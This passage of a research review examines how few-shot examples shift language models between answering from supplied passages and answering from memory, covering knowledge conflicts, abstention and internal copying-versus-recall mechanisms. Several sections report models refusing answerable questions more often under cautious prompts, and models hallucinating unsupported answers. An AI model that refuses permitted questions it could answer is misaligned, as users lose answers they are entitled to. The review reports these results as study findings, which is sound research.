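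The number and choice of examples mattered too, though their order hardly did. With only four examples, GPT-J preferred the new fact on 83.5% of reworded questions, down from 91.0% with none. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the model beginning to distinguish questions that the new fact covers from those it doesn't. With 16 examples, the figure was back to 91.7%. Choosing the 32 examples at random barely changed the result on reworded questions (95.8% instead of 95.2%), but the model retained only 45.0% of the other facts.

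This raises a doubt about using counterfactual examples alone. In Zhou and colleagues' knowledge-conflict experiment, every passage contained an answer to its question, and in their separate abstention experiment, they did not ask the model to fall back on memory. A prompt whose examples all take their answers from the passage might therefore encourage a model to use irrelevant passages, much as the prompt without retain examples did.

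The comparison is limited because Zheng and colleagues checked only which of two answers had the higher probability. A model could prefer "English" to "French" and still write something else. Their supplied material was also a single sentence, as Kortukov and colleagues point out, and a sentence is much easier to use than a page.

In an additional test, Zheng and colleagues replaced the one-sentence facts with longer text from Wikipedia in 100 cases. When the model should have used the new fact, it did so 65% of the time without examples and 75% of the time with them. The share of other facts it left unchanged also rose, from 64% to 73%. Examples thus seem to increase reliance on supplied text more when the relevant fact is harder to find, although 100 cases is a small sample.

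Researchers still use this method. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) trains software to decide which examples to include and how many, and *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its prompts from the same copy, update and retain examples. According to the first paper, too many unhelpful retain examples can push a model "to fall back on outdated parametric memory". Zhou and colleagues saw something similar with factual examples, which a model can also answer from memory.

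### Evidence from later models

No one appears to have repeated the three-way comparison of no examples, factual examples and counterfactual examples on a language model released in 2025 or 2026. Wang and colleagues used a recent model in their image experiments, but they mixed the two kinds of examples in the same sets, so the effect of each kind can't be separated.

In the closest follow-up on text, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) gave altered passages to Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In their standard set-up, they began every prompt with three factual examples to fix the format of the answer. They reasoned that such examples "do not point out which knowledge source to select". That is true of the examples individually, but Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a set of them may not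 be neutral.

With these examples, the three models gave exactly the memorised answer for 22% to 27% of the altered Natural Questions items. The standard set-up had no run without examples, so we can't say whether the examples raised or lowered that share.

Zhao and colleagues also used examples to change how much the models relied on the passage. They used counterfactual examples to increase reliance. To reduce it, they paired a false passage with the true, memorised answer, so that the example showed a model ignoring what it had just read. Their own method, which alters the model's internal activity directly, controlled the choice of source about 7% more accurately than examples did. *REAL* (2025) used the same arrangement of three factual examples and one conflicting passage in its tests on Llama3-8B, and it also did not set out to study the effect of the kind of example.

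Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) also put examples in their prompts, in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, but found much lower memorisation ratios. On Natural Questions, the ratio was between 7% and 18% in all eight models when the memorised answer was right, compared with the 53.3% that Zhou and colleagues found with factual examples. However, Jin, Cao and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write false evidence that read naturally, and supplied three pieces of it per question. This evidence was more coherent than Zhou and colleagues' and there was more of it, so the lower ratios don't show that the examples were harmless.

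For ChatGPT, the ratio was 18% when its memory was correct and the evidence was false, and 51% when its memory was false and the evidence was correct. Jin and colleagues conclude that capable models can be most likely to stick to a remembered answer when it is wrong. Kortukov and colleagues found almost no such effect with real documents, so this too seems to depend on the material and on how researchers count the answers.

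Among newer models, small open ones still answer from memory often enough for examples to matter. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports tests of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on altered Natural Questions items. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B gave the memorised answer in 33.7% of cases and Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, in 46.5%. On a second set of conflicting passages, the four models gave the memorised answer in 45.5% to 50.8% of cases.

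*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found a much weaker effect of memory when models turned structured facts, some true and some false, into ordinary text. On a five-point scale, Kimi K3 rated the text based on false facts only 0.05 points lower than the text based on true ones. The difference was three to four times larger, but still small, when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview was the judge. The two results are compatible because writing up given facts leaves less room for recall than answering a question whose answer the model already knows.

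*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested GPT-5, the most capable model in this group of studies, on questions about cause and effect, some with premises that contradicted what it had learned. The study also trained GPT-4o on 160 counterfactual examples with written explanations. It did not place these examples in the prompt, so it leaves open whether a few of them would still change how a model as capable as GPT-5 uses a passage.

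## Examples when the answer is not in the supplied material

In the experiments on knowledge conflicts, the passage always contained an answer, even if it was false, but real material often doesn't contain one. A search can return passages about the wrong subject, and an answer key may not cover the point a student makes. A model that relies on its material should abstain when the answer is missing, so if examples teach reliance, they should also make abstention more common in these cases.

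However, examples can also change a model's answers for reasons other than making it rely on supplied material. Testing examples without any material can show this, because any improvement must then have another cause.

### With no material at all

When no material is supplied, a hallucination can only mean a false statement. Examples can still help, as they did when GPT-3 answered general-knowledge questions from memory. To find out which examples help most, Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023), in *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, sorted examples by whether the model could answer them from memory, then compared prompts made of "known", "unknown" and "half-known" examples.

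Most of their questions had several right answers, such as the names of US presidents. They scored the model's list of answers with F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's answers that are right and R is the share of the right answers that the model gives. For these questions, a half-known example is one where the model scores about 0.5. For school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a test of whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), the half-known set had three examples the model got right and three it got wrong.

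| Test and model | Unknown | Random | Half-known | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 2 13B (F1) | 17.2 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 18.3 |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 (F1) | 20.3 | 20.0 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 13B (% correct) | 33.1 | 34.8 | 36.4 | 32.0 |
| RTE, Llama 2 13B (% correct) | 72.2 | 79.1 | 79.8 | 79.1 |

Lee and colleagues' results for known and unknown examples are more mixed than their abstract suggests. In the abstract, they warn that unknown examples lower performance, perhaps because they encourage the model to hallucinate instead of searching its memory. But in their introduction, they report no clear winner. The gap between known and unknown examples is about one point on AmbigQA, and unknown examples did slightly better on GSM8K. Unknown examples did much worse on RTE, but that test gives the model both sentences to read, so it reveals little about memory.

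Better support for the warning comes from an experiment that kept the example questions fixed and varied only which correct answer appeared. For instance, an example about US presidents could name a famous president or an obscure one. Llama 2 tended to get higher F1 scores when it knew the answers in the examples better. But F1 falls both when a model invents answers and when it leaves out correct ones, so a lower score doesn't establish that the model hallucinated more.

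The order of answers in the examples also had an effect. When the examples listed their answers alphabetically, Llama 2's own answers on AmbigQA agreed with alphabetical order 87% of the time, compared with 56% after randomly ordered lists. Alphabetical lists also led to about 1.5 more answers per question on average, which gave the model more chances to be wrong.

Examples appear to have a much larger effect in *Med-HALT* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2023), a test made up of medical exam questions from four countries and queries about research papers. GPT-3.5 got 7.31% right with no examples. Its accuracy rose as the researchers added examples, but levelled off after about three. They concluded that without examples the model largely hallucinates in medicine.

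However, GPT-3.5 scored 23% to 25% when Pal and colleagues compared differently worded prompts, so a lack of medical knowledge can't fully explain a score of 7%. The tasks are unusual. In one, the prompt proposes a randomly chosen option as the correct answer and the model must assess it. In another, "None of the above" replaces the correct option. The model also had to reply in a format that software could read. A few examples would make the tasks and the format clearer, which could explain the large gain and why the gain stopped so soon.

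Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for false answers to questions that a model can answer correctly. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a prompt with three examples, asked each question six times, and kept the questions that the model got right every time. They then asked those questions again with a single example and a new instruction. The models got about 4% to 6% of the questions from TriviaQA wrong, and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions.

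Even harmless instructions had this effect. Llama 3.1 had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate" and one example about the author of *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Chance probably explains few of these errors, because the models had given either six right answers or six wrong ones to nearly every question. The experiment changed the instruction and the number of examples together, so it doesn't show that having fewer examples caused the errors.

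Simhi and colleagues found that models made 9% to 43% of such errors with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. An instruction to abstain when unsure would probably fail to prevent many of these high-certainty errors.

### Three examples or a better question

When there is material but it lacks the answer, hallucination means an unsupported answer, whether or not it is true.

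Zhou and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 on 113 multiple-choice questions about recent news, each with documents from a web search. They added "I don't know" to the options, and it was the correct choice for the 50 questions whose documents lacked the answer. One of these asked about the runner Mo Farah's childhood, but the document was a short biography of an energy campaigner. The researchers compared the same wordings as in their experiment on false passages.

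| Wording | Correct abstentions, no examples (%) | Correct abstentions, three examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.6 | 73.5 |
| "Based on the given text" added | 65.3 | 81.6 |
| Instruction added | 81.6 | 85.7 |
| Opinion wording | 83.3 | 87.8 |
| Opinion wording and instruction | 87.8 | 89.8 |

Three examples more than doubled abstention with the plain prompt. But adding the words "based on the given text" without examples produced most of that gain, and the best wording without examples did better than the plain prompt with them. When the wording was already good, examples added only two points. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/49, which suggests that one question was dropped because its prompt was too long, and that the two-point difference is a single question.

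The extra abstentions had no cost, because the model answered every answerable question correctly under every prompt. Zhou and colleagues also measured how well the probability of "I don't know" tracked whether the documents lacked the answer, using the Brier score:

B = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − uᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the model gives to "I don't know" on question i, and uᵢ is 1 if the question is unanswerable and 0 if it is answerable. Lower scores are better. With the plain prompt, the model scored 0.294 without examples and 0.112 with them. A model that always gave "I don't know" a probability equal to the share of unanswerable questions would score about 0.25. So the model was worse than this baseline at recognising missing answers without examples, and much better with them.

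The examples may have taught the model to check the documents, or only that "I don't know" was an acceptable answer. Zhou and colleagues picked the three examples at random from questions asked in 2023. If "I don't know" was correct as often for those questions as for the test questions, there was an 83% chance that at least one example ended with it.

### Examples that never abstain

To separate these explanations, we need examples in which the model never abstains. Park, Choi and colleagues (2024) used such examples in *Enhancing Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with In-Context Learning*, though not for this purpose. They took them unaltered from the 2016 version of SQuAD, a set of passages and questions in which every passage contains the answer. The second version, released in 2018, added unanswerable questions.

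The test questions came with five passages from Wikipedia. With or without examples, the instruction told the model to reply "unanswerable" if it couldn't find the answer in the passages, so the examples couldn't have taught the model that it was allowed to abstain.

All three models abstained more on the Natural Questions items after seeing three example questions that all had answers. The recognition view suggests that a model mainly copies the pattern of its examples, in which case the models should have abstained less.

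| Model | Examples | Correct abstentions on unanswerable items (%) | Correct answers on answerable items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 45.6 | 41.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Three | 67.3 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | None | 35.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Three | 39.5 | 62.7 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | None | 31.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Three | 42.0 | 67.3 |

The size of the gain depends on the model. On a second set of questions, GPT-3.5 improved from 31.4% to 57.1%, while Llama 3 improved only from 22.3% to 23.7%.

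The teaching view predicts this result, but the format of the replies may also explain part of it. Park and colleagues counted an abstention only if the reply contained the word "unanswerable", and they cut replies off after ten tokens. A reply that began "The provided passages do not mention" could have been cut off before that word. Examples with very short answers would have fixed this without making the model better at noticing that the answer was missing. Counting every refusal, however phrased, would show how much of the gain remains.

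A more recent paper, *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026), tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, without examples. Software removed the format problem by forcing every reply into a fixed form in which the model had to choose "answer" or "abstain". When the passages lacked the answer and the instruction explicitly allowed abstention, the models answered at most 3% of the questions, which left almost no room for examples to improve the result.

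One of the three was Llama 3.1 8B, which therefore abstained on at least 97% of these questions. Park and colleagues' Llama 3, with nearly nine times as many parameters, abstained on 35.6% without examples and 39.5% with three. Both experiments used Natural Questions and passages that a search had ranked highly. The models and the exact questions differ, but the required choice between answering and abstaining probably accounts for much of the gap.

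Setiawan's models answered 41.6% of the questions when one of the passages contained a planted false answer, so they weren't refusing everything. They were apparently responding to whether the passages seemed to contain an answer, which is a different skill from checking whether that answer is true.

Even a model trained to abstain can still depend on an instruction to do so. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. This favours the redundancy view, at least for a model with that training.

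### Better judgement or more refusals

A model may abstain more because it has become better at recognising missing answers, or just because it refuses more readily. Park and colleagues' main experiment used examples with questions similar to the one being asked. When they gave GPT-3.5 three randomly chosen examples instead, it abstained correctly on 70.0% of unanswerable items, slightly more than with similar ones. Random examples made GPT-3.5 more cautious, but they also lowered its accuracy on answerable items from 41.5% with no examples to 36.5%, while similar examples raised it to 42.6%. Random examples did not lower Llama 3's accuracy on answerable items, which was 59.3% with three of them and 58.8% with none.

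Accuracy can't fully settle the question, because GPT-3.5 got more than half of the answerable items wrong and could have refused many of those without lowering its accuracy.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, directly counted how often three sizes of Qwen2.5, a 2024 model, refused answerable questions. The questions are all clear, but some lack information needed to answer them. For example, one gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y without defining y. They compared a default prompt with one that added five examples, one of them unanswerable. In early trials, a single unanswerable example was enough to prompt abstention, and this mix gave the best balance.

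A standard measure from signal detection theory helps to interpret their results. Suppose the model has some level of doubt about each question and refuses when the doubt passes a threshold. If H is the share of unanswerable questions it refuses and F is the share of answerable ones it refuses, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Lowering the threshold raises H and F but leaves d′ unchanged, provided that doubt follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of question. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds better, and 0 means that it doesn't separate them at all. The refusal rates in the table are Liang and colleagues', and the values of d′ follow from them.

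| Model | Prompt | Unanswerable questions refused (%) | Answerable questions refused (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Default | 9.4 | 18.8 | −0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Five examples | 59.2 | 23.2 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Default | 47.2 | 12.7 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Five examples | 45.9 | 12.5 | 1.05 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Default | 56.9 | 11.5 | 1.37 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Five examples | 66.2 | 15.0 | 1.45 |

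Without examples, the smallest model refused answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones, and adding examples greatly improved its ability to tell them apart. The largest model refused both kinds of question more often with examples, but d′, which measures how well it distinguishes them, hardly changed, so it mostly just became more likely to refuse. The mid-sized model refused about as often as before, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 62.4% to 58.8%.

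But the examples also improved the explanations that came with refusals. Liang and colleagues checked whether a model that refused correctly stated what was missing. The 7-billion-parameter model did this for 2.3% of unanswerable questions by default and 36.7% with examples, although it refused no more of them. With examples, it correctly stated what was missing in 80% of its refusals. Perhaps it could already identify the missing information, and the examples showed that a refusal should include it. These explanations could be more useful to a user than a few extra refusals.

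Training a model on answerable questions can have the opposite effect to putting them in its prompt. After Liang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model without any unanswerable questions, it refused only 4.4% of the unanswerable questions in the test, fewer than before training. In Park and colleagues' study, answerable examples in the prompt increased abstention. A few such examples evidently don't teach a model to answer everything, at least when the instruction allows abstention.

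Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, studied judgement in 16 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly without supplying any material. They define a Refusal Index:

ρ = Corr(Rank(rᵢ), Rank(wᵢ))

Here rᵢ is the probability that the model refuses question i, and wᵢ is the probability that it would get the question wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong. It doesn't depend directly on how often the model refuses overall. The index is estimated from two runs because a single run doesn't show either probability. The model may refuse questions in the first run, and it has to answer the refused ones in the second.

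They increased the number of examples ending in "UNANSWERED", typically from none to six out of ten, and made the instruction more cautious at the same time. For the five models in their main comparison, the refusal rate rose between the least and most cautious runs by an average of 98% of its mean, while the share of correct answers fell by 80% of its mean. The index rose by only 7% of its mean, indicating little overall improvement in judgement, although one model, Gemma 3 12B, improved by 42%.

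The examples may be partly responsible. One asks when Baleka Mbete became deputy president of South Africa. It ends in "2008" in the prompt that makes the model answer, and in "UNANSWERED" in the most cautious prompt. The label therefore depends on how cautious the researchers want the model to be, not on what the model knows. A model can't learn from such an example which questions to refuse. Using "UNANSWERED" only for questions the model gets wrong would be more informative, and researchers could find those questions by the method Lee and colleagues used to sort their examples.

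The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 had an index of 0.52 and GPT-4.1 had 0.28, with the same questions and method. Pan and colleagues also gave five open models passages that lacked the answer. The average index was 0.32, compared with 0.48 on questions without passages. The two figures come from partly different questions, but they suggest that irrelevant material can make a model worse at identifying questions it can't answer correctly.

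### When passages contradict each other

Supplied material can also fail to settle a question because its passages contradict each other. Park and colleagues added a false passage to five retrieved passages that already contained the right answer, and told the model to reply "conflict" if the passages gave different answers. This time, some of the examples showed such a conflict.

| Examples in the prompt | Llama 3: conflicts found (%) | Qwen1.5: conflicts found (%) | GPT-3.5: conflicts found (%) |
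|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 8.8 | 28.7 |
| Five ordinary | 24.4 | 16.6 | 23.7 |
| Three ordinary, two with a conflict | 35.2 | 24.2 | 31.6 |

In prompts with five examples, replacing two ordinary examples with conflicting ones helped every model on these Natural Questions items. Ordinary examples affected these items much less consistently than items with missing answers. Perhaps a model searching for an answer can detect that there isn't one, but stops searching once it finds one, before it reaches a passage that contradicts it.

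Park and colleagues also checked how often models reported a conflict where there was none. With three ordinary examples, GPT-3.5's false alarms rose from 17.1% to 20.8%, while the share of real conflicts it found barely increased, from 28.7% to 29.2%. Llama 3 improved on both measures. It found 15.3% of real conflicts instead of 10.7%, and its false alarms fell from 2.25% to 1.35%. Even with two conflicting examples in the prompt, however, Llama 3 missed about 65% of the contradictions.

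## What changes inside the model

On the teaching view, examples lead the model to give more weight to the passage and less to its memory. The evidence so far has come from what models write, which can change for several reasons. Researchers can also look inside a model if its developer has released the weights. They have learned a good deal about how models copy from a prompt and how they recall facts, but they have studied much less how examples affect the balance between the two.

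### Two routes to an answer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in it. Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward part. An attention head gives every earlier token a weight and brings in information from the tokens with the largest weights. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to score every possible next token.

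Attention heads copy text from the prompt. The best-known kind is the induction head. Suppose the altered passage about the First World War contains "declared war on Taiwan", and the model has just written "declared war on". An induction head attends to the token that followed those words in the passage and raises the score of "Taiwan". Other heads match more loosely, so they can still locate the relevant text when a question is worded differently. This copying doesn't require knowledge of the subject, and it works with invented names.

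Recall depends mainly on the feed-forward layers. As the model processes a subject's name, these layers add associated facts to the list of numbers that represents the subject. Attention heads then carry the relevant fact to the last token, where it raises the score of the memorised answer, "Germany".

Because all the parts add to the same list, the score of a candidate answer w is roughly a sum:

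s(w) = c(w) + m(w) + r(w)

Here c(w) is the contribution of copying, m(w) that of recall, and r(w) that of everything else. It is only roughly a sum because later layers react to what earlier ones have added. The odds of the passage's answer against the memorised one depend on the difference between their scores:

P(passage's answer) / P(memorised answer) = exp[ s(passage's answer) − s(memorised answer) ]

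Here are some invented figures for the altered passage, leaving out r(w).

| Contribution | "Germany" (memory) | "Taiwan" (passage) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Copying | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Total | 5.5 | 4.5 |

"Germany" leads "Taiwan" by 5.5 to 4.5, so a model that gives one of these two answers will output "Germany" 73% of the time. If examples add 2 to the copying score of "Taiwan", it leads by 6.5 to 5.5 and the model outputs "Taiwan" 73% of the time. Adding 2 multiplies the odds of "Taiwan" over "Germany" by about 7.4, close to the sevenfold change that Zhou and colleagues saw with counterfactual examples.

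Subtracting 2 from the recall score of "Germany" would give the same probabilities, so we can't tell from the answers whether examples strengthen copying or weaken recall. Examples with short answers might also add 3 to the scores of both names, because both are names. The model would then be less likely to begin with "According to the passage", and more of its answers would match exactly, but the odds between "Taiwan" and "Germany" would stay the same. This is what we would expect on the recognition view.

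The two routes also differ in how easily a model picks up new facts. In *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 50 examples about invented words. When the examples stayed in the prompt, all four models recalled the facts perfectly. When the researchers instead trained the models on the examples for 2 or 20 steps and removed them from the prompt, the models recalled at most 5% of the facts. Copying from a prompt is evidently easy even for a model with about a billion parameters, at least when it hasn't memorised a conflicting answer.

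### How training sets the balance

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, so they knew exactly which facts the models could have memorised. They tested whether a model could recall these facts without help and whether it could read facts about unfamiliar people from a text. They also checked which answer it gave when a text contradicted a fact it had memorised.

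When each fact appeared only once in a document, the models learned only to recall memorised facts. When documents repeated the facts in different words, the models also learned to use the prompt, and they learned this before they learned to recall, possibly because one copying mechanism works for every fact, while a model has to memorise each fact separately. But these models followed the prompt in every kind of conflict between the prompt and memorised facts, even when they had memorised the true answer well.

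Kim and colleagues altered 1% of the facts in the first paragraphs of the training documents, so that later paragraphs contradicted them. The models gradually came to rely on memory over the text, but they also got worse at using the text to answer questions about unfamiliar people, and by the end they answered only 31.5% of those correctly. Their attention had moved from the text to the person's name, which suggests that the copying mechanism had weakened from lack of use.

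In ordinary text, a few people appear very often and most appear rarely. When the researchers made the training data uneven in this way, the models' accuracy on unfamiliar people was 84.0%. The models also began to rely on memory for people who appeared often and on the text for people who appeared rarely. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) had already proposed that uneven data could help a model keep both abilities.

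Kim and colleagues then tested two larger models trained on real text, before and after training to follow instructions. The memorisation ratios in the table are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Stage | Memorised answer (%) | Answer from the text (%) | Memorisation ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | Before | 86.8 | 5.3 | 94 |
| Pythia-6.9B | After | 18.3 | 77.7 | 19 |
| Olmo-7B | Before | 55.1 | 38.9 | 59 |
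| Olmo-7B | After | 21.4 | 71.6 | 23 |

For Pythia, this is a much larger change than Zhou and colleagues obtained with counterfactual examples. In a further experiment on the invented biographies, just 500 steps of extra training on texts without errors made a model rely more on the prompt, while the same amount of training on texts with errors made it rely more on memory.

The same examples could therefore have a large effect on one model and almost none on another, depending on how each was trained. This may be one reason results from 2022 and 2023 don't fully apply to newer models.

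### Changing the balance directly

If copying and recall compete, strengthening one or weakening the other should change the answer. Kim and colleagues list several earlier attempts to do this by manipulating attention, including one by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick in 2023. Zhao and colleagues' method also intervenes inside the model. Such interventions are stronger evidence than measurements alone because they test whether a part of the model affects the answer.

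*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ParamMute, which suppresses feed-forward layers that are important for recall and also trains the model on 32,580 cases, with CoCoLex, which favours copying while the model is writing. One test used questions that take several steps to answer, with a false statement in the passage at every step. Llama-3-8B chose the passage's answer 37.3% of the time when instructed to answer strictly from the passage, and 81.4% of the time with ParamMute. On FaithEval, a set of science questions with false passages, ParamMute made almost no difference (68.5% against 67.1%).

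CoCoLex did worse, although 98.9% of the words in its answers came from the passage. On simpler questions with one false statement, its written answers contained the passage's answer only 37.4% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the plain instruction. Long and colleagues think it copied indiscriminately. Copying more isn't enough to make a model usefully faithful, because it has to copy the part that answers the question.

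### Copy-Paste

Long and colleagues' own method, Copy-Paste, starts from an observation about 839 questions that six models had answered from supplied passages. Models that copied more had fewer hallucinations, meaning statements that the passage didn't support. The researchers measured copying in two ways:

κ = (1/|A|) Σ |f|  and  δ = (1/|A|) Σ |f|²

|A| is the length of the answer in tokens, and |f| is the length of each copied fragment. Coverage, κ, is the share of the answer that comes from the passage. Density, δ, gives extra credit for long fragments. If a ten-token answer contains copied fragments of five and three tokens, its coverage is 0.8 and its density is 3.4. Eight separate copied words would give the same coverage but a density of only 0.8.

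They wrote three kinds of prompt to increase copying, none of which contains a worked example:

- CP-Order tells the model to extract the relevant sentences word for word and put them in a sensible order.
- CP-Link does the same but lets the model add short linking sentences of up to 15 words.
- CP-Refine has the model write an answer and then revise it for up to five rounds, following comments from a second model on copying, relevance and fluency.

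The table shows how well the passage supported the answers, as an average of scores from two automatic checkers.

| Model | Answer strictly from the passage | Cite the passage | CP-Order | CP-Link | CP-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77.6 | 60.5 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 77.4 | 91.4 | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.5 | 81.6 | 91.7 | 86.8 | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9 | 74.6 | 91.0 | 80.5 | 88.9 |

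Telling the model to copy from the passage made its answers clearly more faithful than telling it to use the passage. Part of this gain is automatic, because a passage nearly always supports a sentence copied from it. The faithfulness scores don't show whether the copied sentences answer the question. CP-Refine's answers were the most relevant of the three and read more naturally than CP-Order's.

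The second stage trained a model to prefer such answers without a special prompt. For each of 365 questions with passages, DeepSeek-V3 wrote six responses, three with Copy-Paste prompts and three with ordinary ones. Software removed poor responses, and another model ranked the rest. When the correct answer was available, the researchers added it to the end of the best response and added wrong answers to the other copied responses. They then trained the model to prefer the best response to each of the others.

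On FaithEval, the trained version of Llama 3.1 8B chose the passage's answer 92.6% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the untrained model with an instruction to use the passage. The training set included 241 other FaithEval questions, so practice on the same kind of question may explain some of this gain. But the trained model also did better on multi-step questions with a false statement at every step, which were not in the training set. Its accuracy on these was 83.5%, compared with 13.5–15.5% for the two comparison methods.

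Copying was only one of the causes. The model did worse when the researchers trained it on ordinary answers instead of copied ones. When they kept the copied answers but didn't add the correct and wrong conclusions, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. The training seems to have taught the model both to quote the passage and to commit to its conclusion.

### Tracing words to their source

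To find out what had changed inside the model, Long and colleagues built a tool that traces words in an answer to the passage or to memory:

1. The model answers the question without the passage. The tool treats the words in this answer as signs of memorised knowledge.
2. The model answers again with the passage, reasoning step by step. At each step, the tool lists the most probable next words.
3. The tool works down the list, skipping words such as "the". It stops without counting anything if it reaches a word that belongs to text shared by the passage and the first answer.
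4. Otherwise, it counts the first new word found in the passage as coming from the passage, or the first new word found in the first answer as coming from memory. It records the word's probability and the model's internal state at that step.

Both the untrained and the trained models drew more on the passage than on memory, but the trained models did so more strongly and from earlier in the answer. Training considerably changed the models' internal states for words from memory but appeared to change those for words from the passage very little. Long and colleagues infer that training weakened the model's confidence in its memory and had little effect on how it read the passage.

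This is plausible, but the tool sorts words by where they appear, which isn't necessarily why the model favoured them. It can also count candidate words that the model never wrote. The probabilities can't distinguish weaker recall from stronger copying, for the same reason that the invented figures for "Taiwan" and "Germany" couldn't. The argument for weaker recall therefore depends on the internal states, which the researchers compared by eye after reducing them to two dimensions. The researchers suggest that induction heads explain the benefit of copying, since each copied word helps a head find the next one, but they didn't measure any heads.

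They also didn't test prompts with examples. It would be easy to run the same tool on one model with and without examples, and the result would bear directly on the teaching view.

### Familiar names make reading easier

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found in *MemoReason* that when a model fails to follow a passage, it rarely gives the memorised answer instead. This conflicts with the simple picture of two competing routes, in which the model should give the memorised answer. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each text by replacing names, dates and numbers with invented ones, while keeping the structure and reasoning the same. A fictitious version of the article on the Apollo programme, for example, describes a programme that never existed.

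All nine models tested did worse on the fictitious texts when the answer required reasoning and changed with the text. The average drop was between 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on questions that needed inference. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model in the test, dropped 7.8 points on the reasoning questions.

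But when models got these questions wrong, they gave the answer from the real article only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 325 wrong answers, and about six or seven of them matched the real facts. The memorisation ratio would miss nearly all of these errors.

Memory seems to help models work with a text even when they don't take the answer from memory. Models may keep track of familiar people and events more easily, or invented names may be harder to process. The second explanation can't easily account for why the drop was much less consistent on questions whose answers stayed the same, since those texts were full of invented names too. Only three of the nine models did significantly worse on those questions. Tighidet and colleagues do not determine the mechanism.

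They also varied the share of names and numbers they replaced. Accuracy fell as that share approached half, then partly recovered as the text became fully fictitious. A text that mixes real and invented details seems to be harder for a model to read than one that is entirely invented, probably because the familiar names lead the model to recall facts that the text contradicts. Altered passages like those Longpre and colleagues introduced also mix real and invented details, so they may overstate how hard it is for a model to read material about something wholly new.

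Relying more on the prompt can also hurt performance when a task needs memory. *Task Matters* (2026) found that repeating information in the prompt made models rely on it more, which helped with tasks that needed only the prompt and hurt those that needed memorised knowledge. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Harnessing the Unseen* that being better at finding information in a long prompt can interfere with recall.

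### What happens when examples are added

None of these experiments isolates the effect of examples. Kim and colleagues varied the training data, Long and colleagues varied the instructions and the training, and Tighidet and colleagues varied the text.

Researchers have traced the effects of examples inside models, but mostly in tasks without a passage. The clearest case is work on function vectors, which are patterns of internal activity that examples produce. Adding a function vector to a model that has seen no examples can make the model perform the same task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* points out that this research concentrated on tasks a model answers from memory, such as naming a country's capital. In those tasks, the examples seem to indicate which fact to recall, much as the recognition view proposes. This research doesn't establish whether examples can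 produce a similar pattern for "answer from the passage".

Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the mechanism in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*. They gave GPT-5.2 60 kinds of science problem that it could solve with a well-known formula, such as using Newton's law of cooling to predict when an object will reach a given temperature. The model saw either no examples or ten, each with measurements and the right answer but no working. The examples followed the same formula, so they agreed with what the model already knew.

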